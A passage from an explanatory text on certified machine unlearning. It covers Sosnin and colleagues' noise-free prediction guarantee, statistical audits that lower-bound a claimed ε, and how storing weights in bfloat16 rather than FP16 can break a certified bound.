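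Sosnin and colleagues propose a use for the box that needs no noise. If every set of weights in the box assigns an input to the same class, deleting up to n examples can't change that prediction. An owner could keep a network online while deletion requests stay below n, as long as it answers only queries with this guarantee. The guarantee covers only the predicted class, so anyone with access to the weights could still search them for traces of the deleted data.

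### Checking certificates in practice

Outsiders can test a claimed guarantee by using statistical tests to put a lower limit on ε, as *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) does. If the limit is above the claimed value, the claim is very probably false, but passing the test doesn't prove the guarantee.

Rounding can also break a certificate, because the proofs treat weights as exact numbers. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (2026) therefore checks the weights the owner releases. For one of the four existing methods it examined, the median error was 8.9% and the median certified limit was 14.1%, so the bound was fairly tight. In one comparison of number formats, weights stored in bfloat16 could not meet the declared limit, but weights stored in the equally compact FP16 could. Rounding to bfloat16 can change a weight by up to about 0.4%, eight times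 as much as rounding to FP16.
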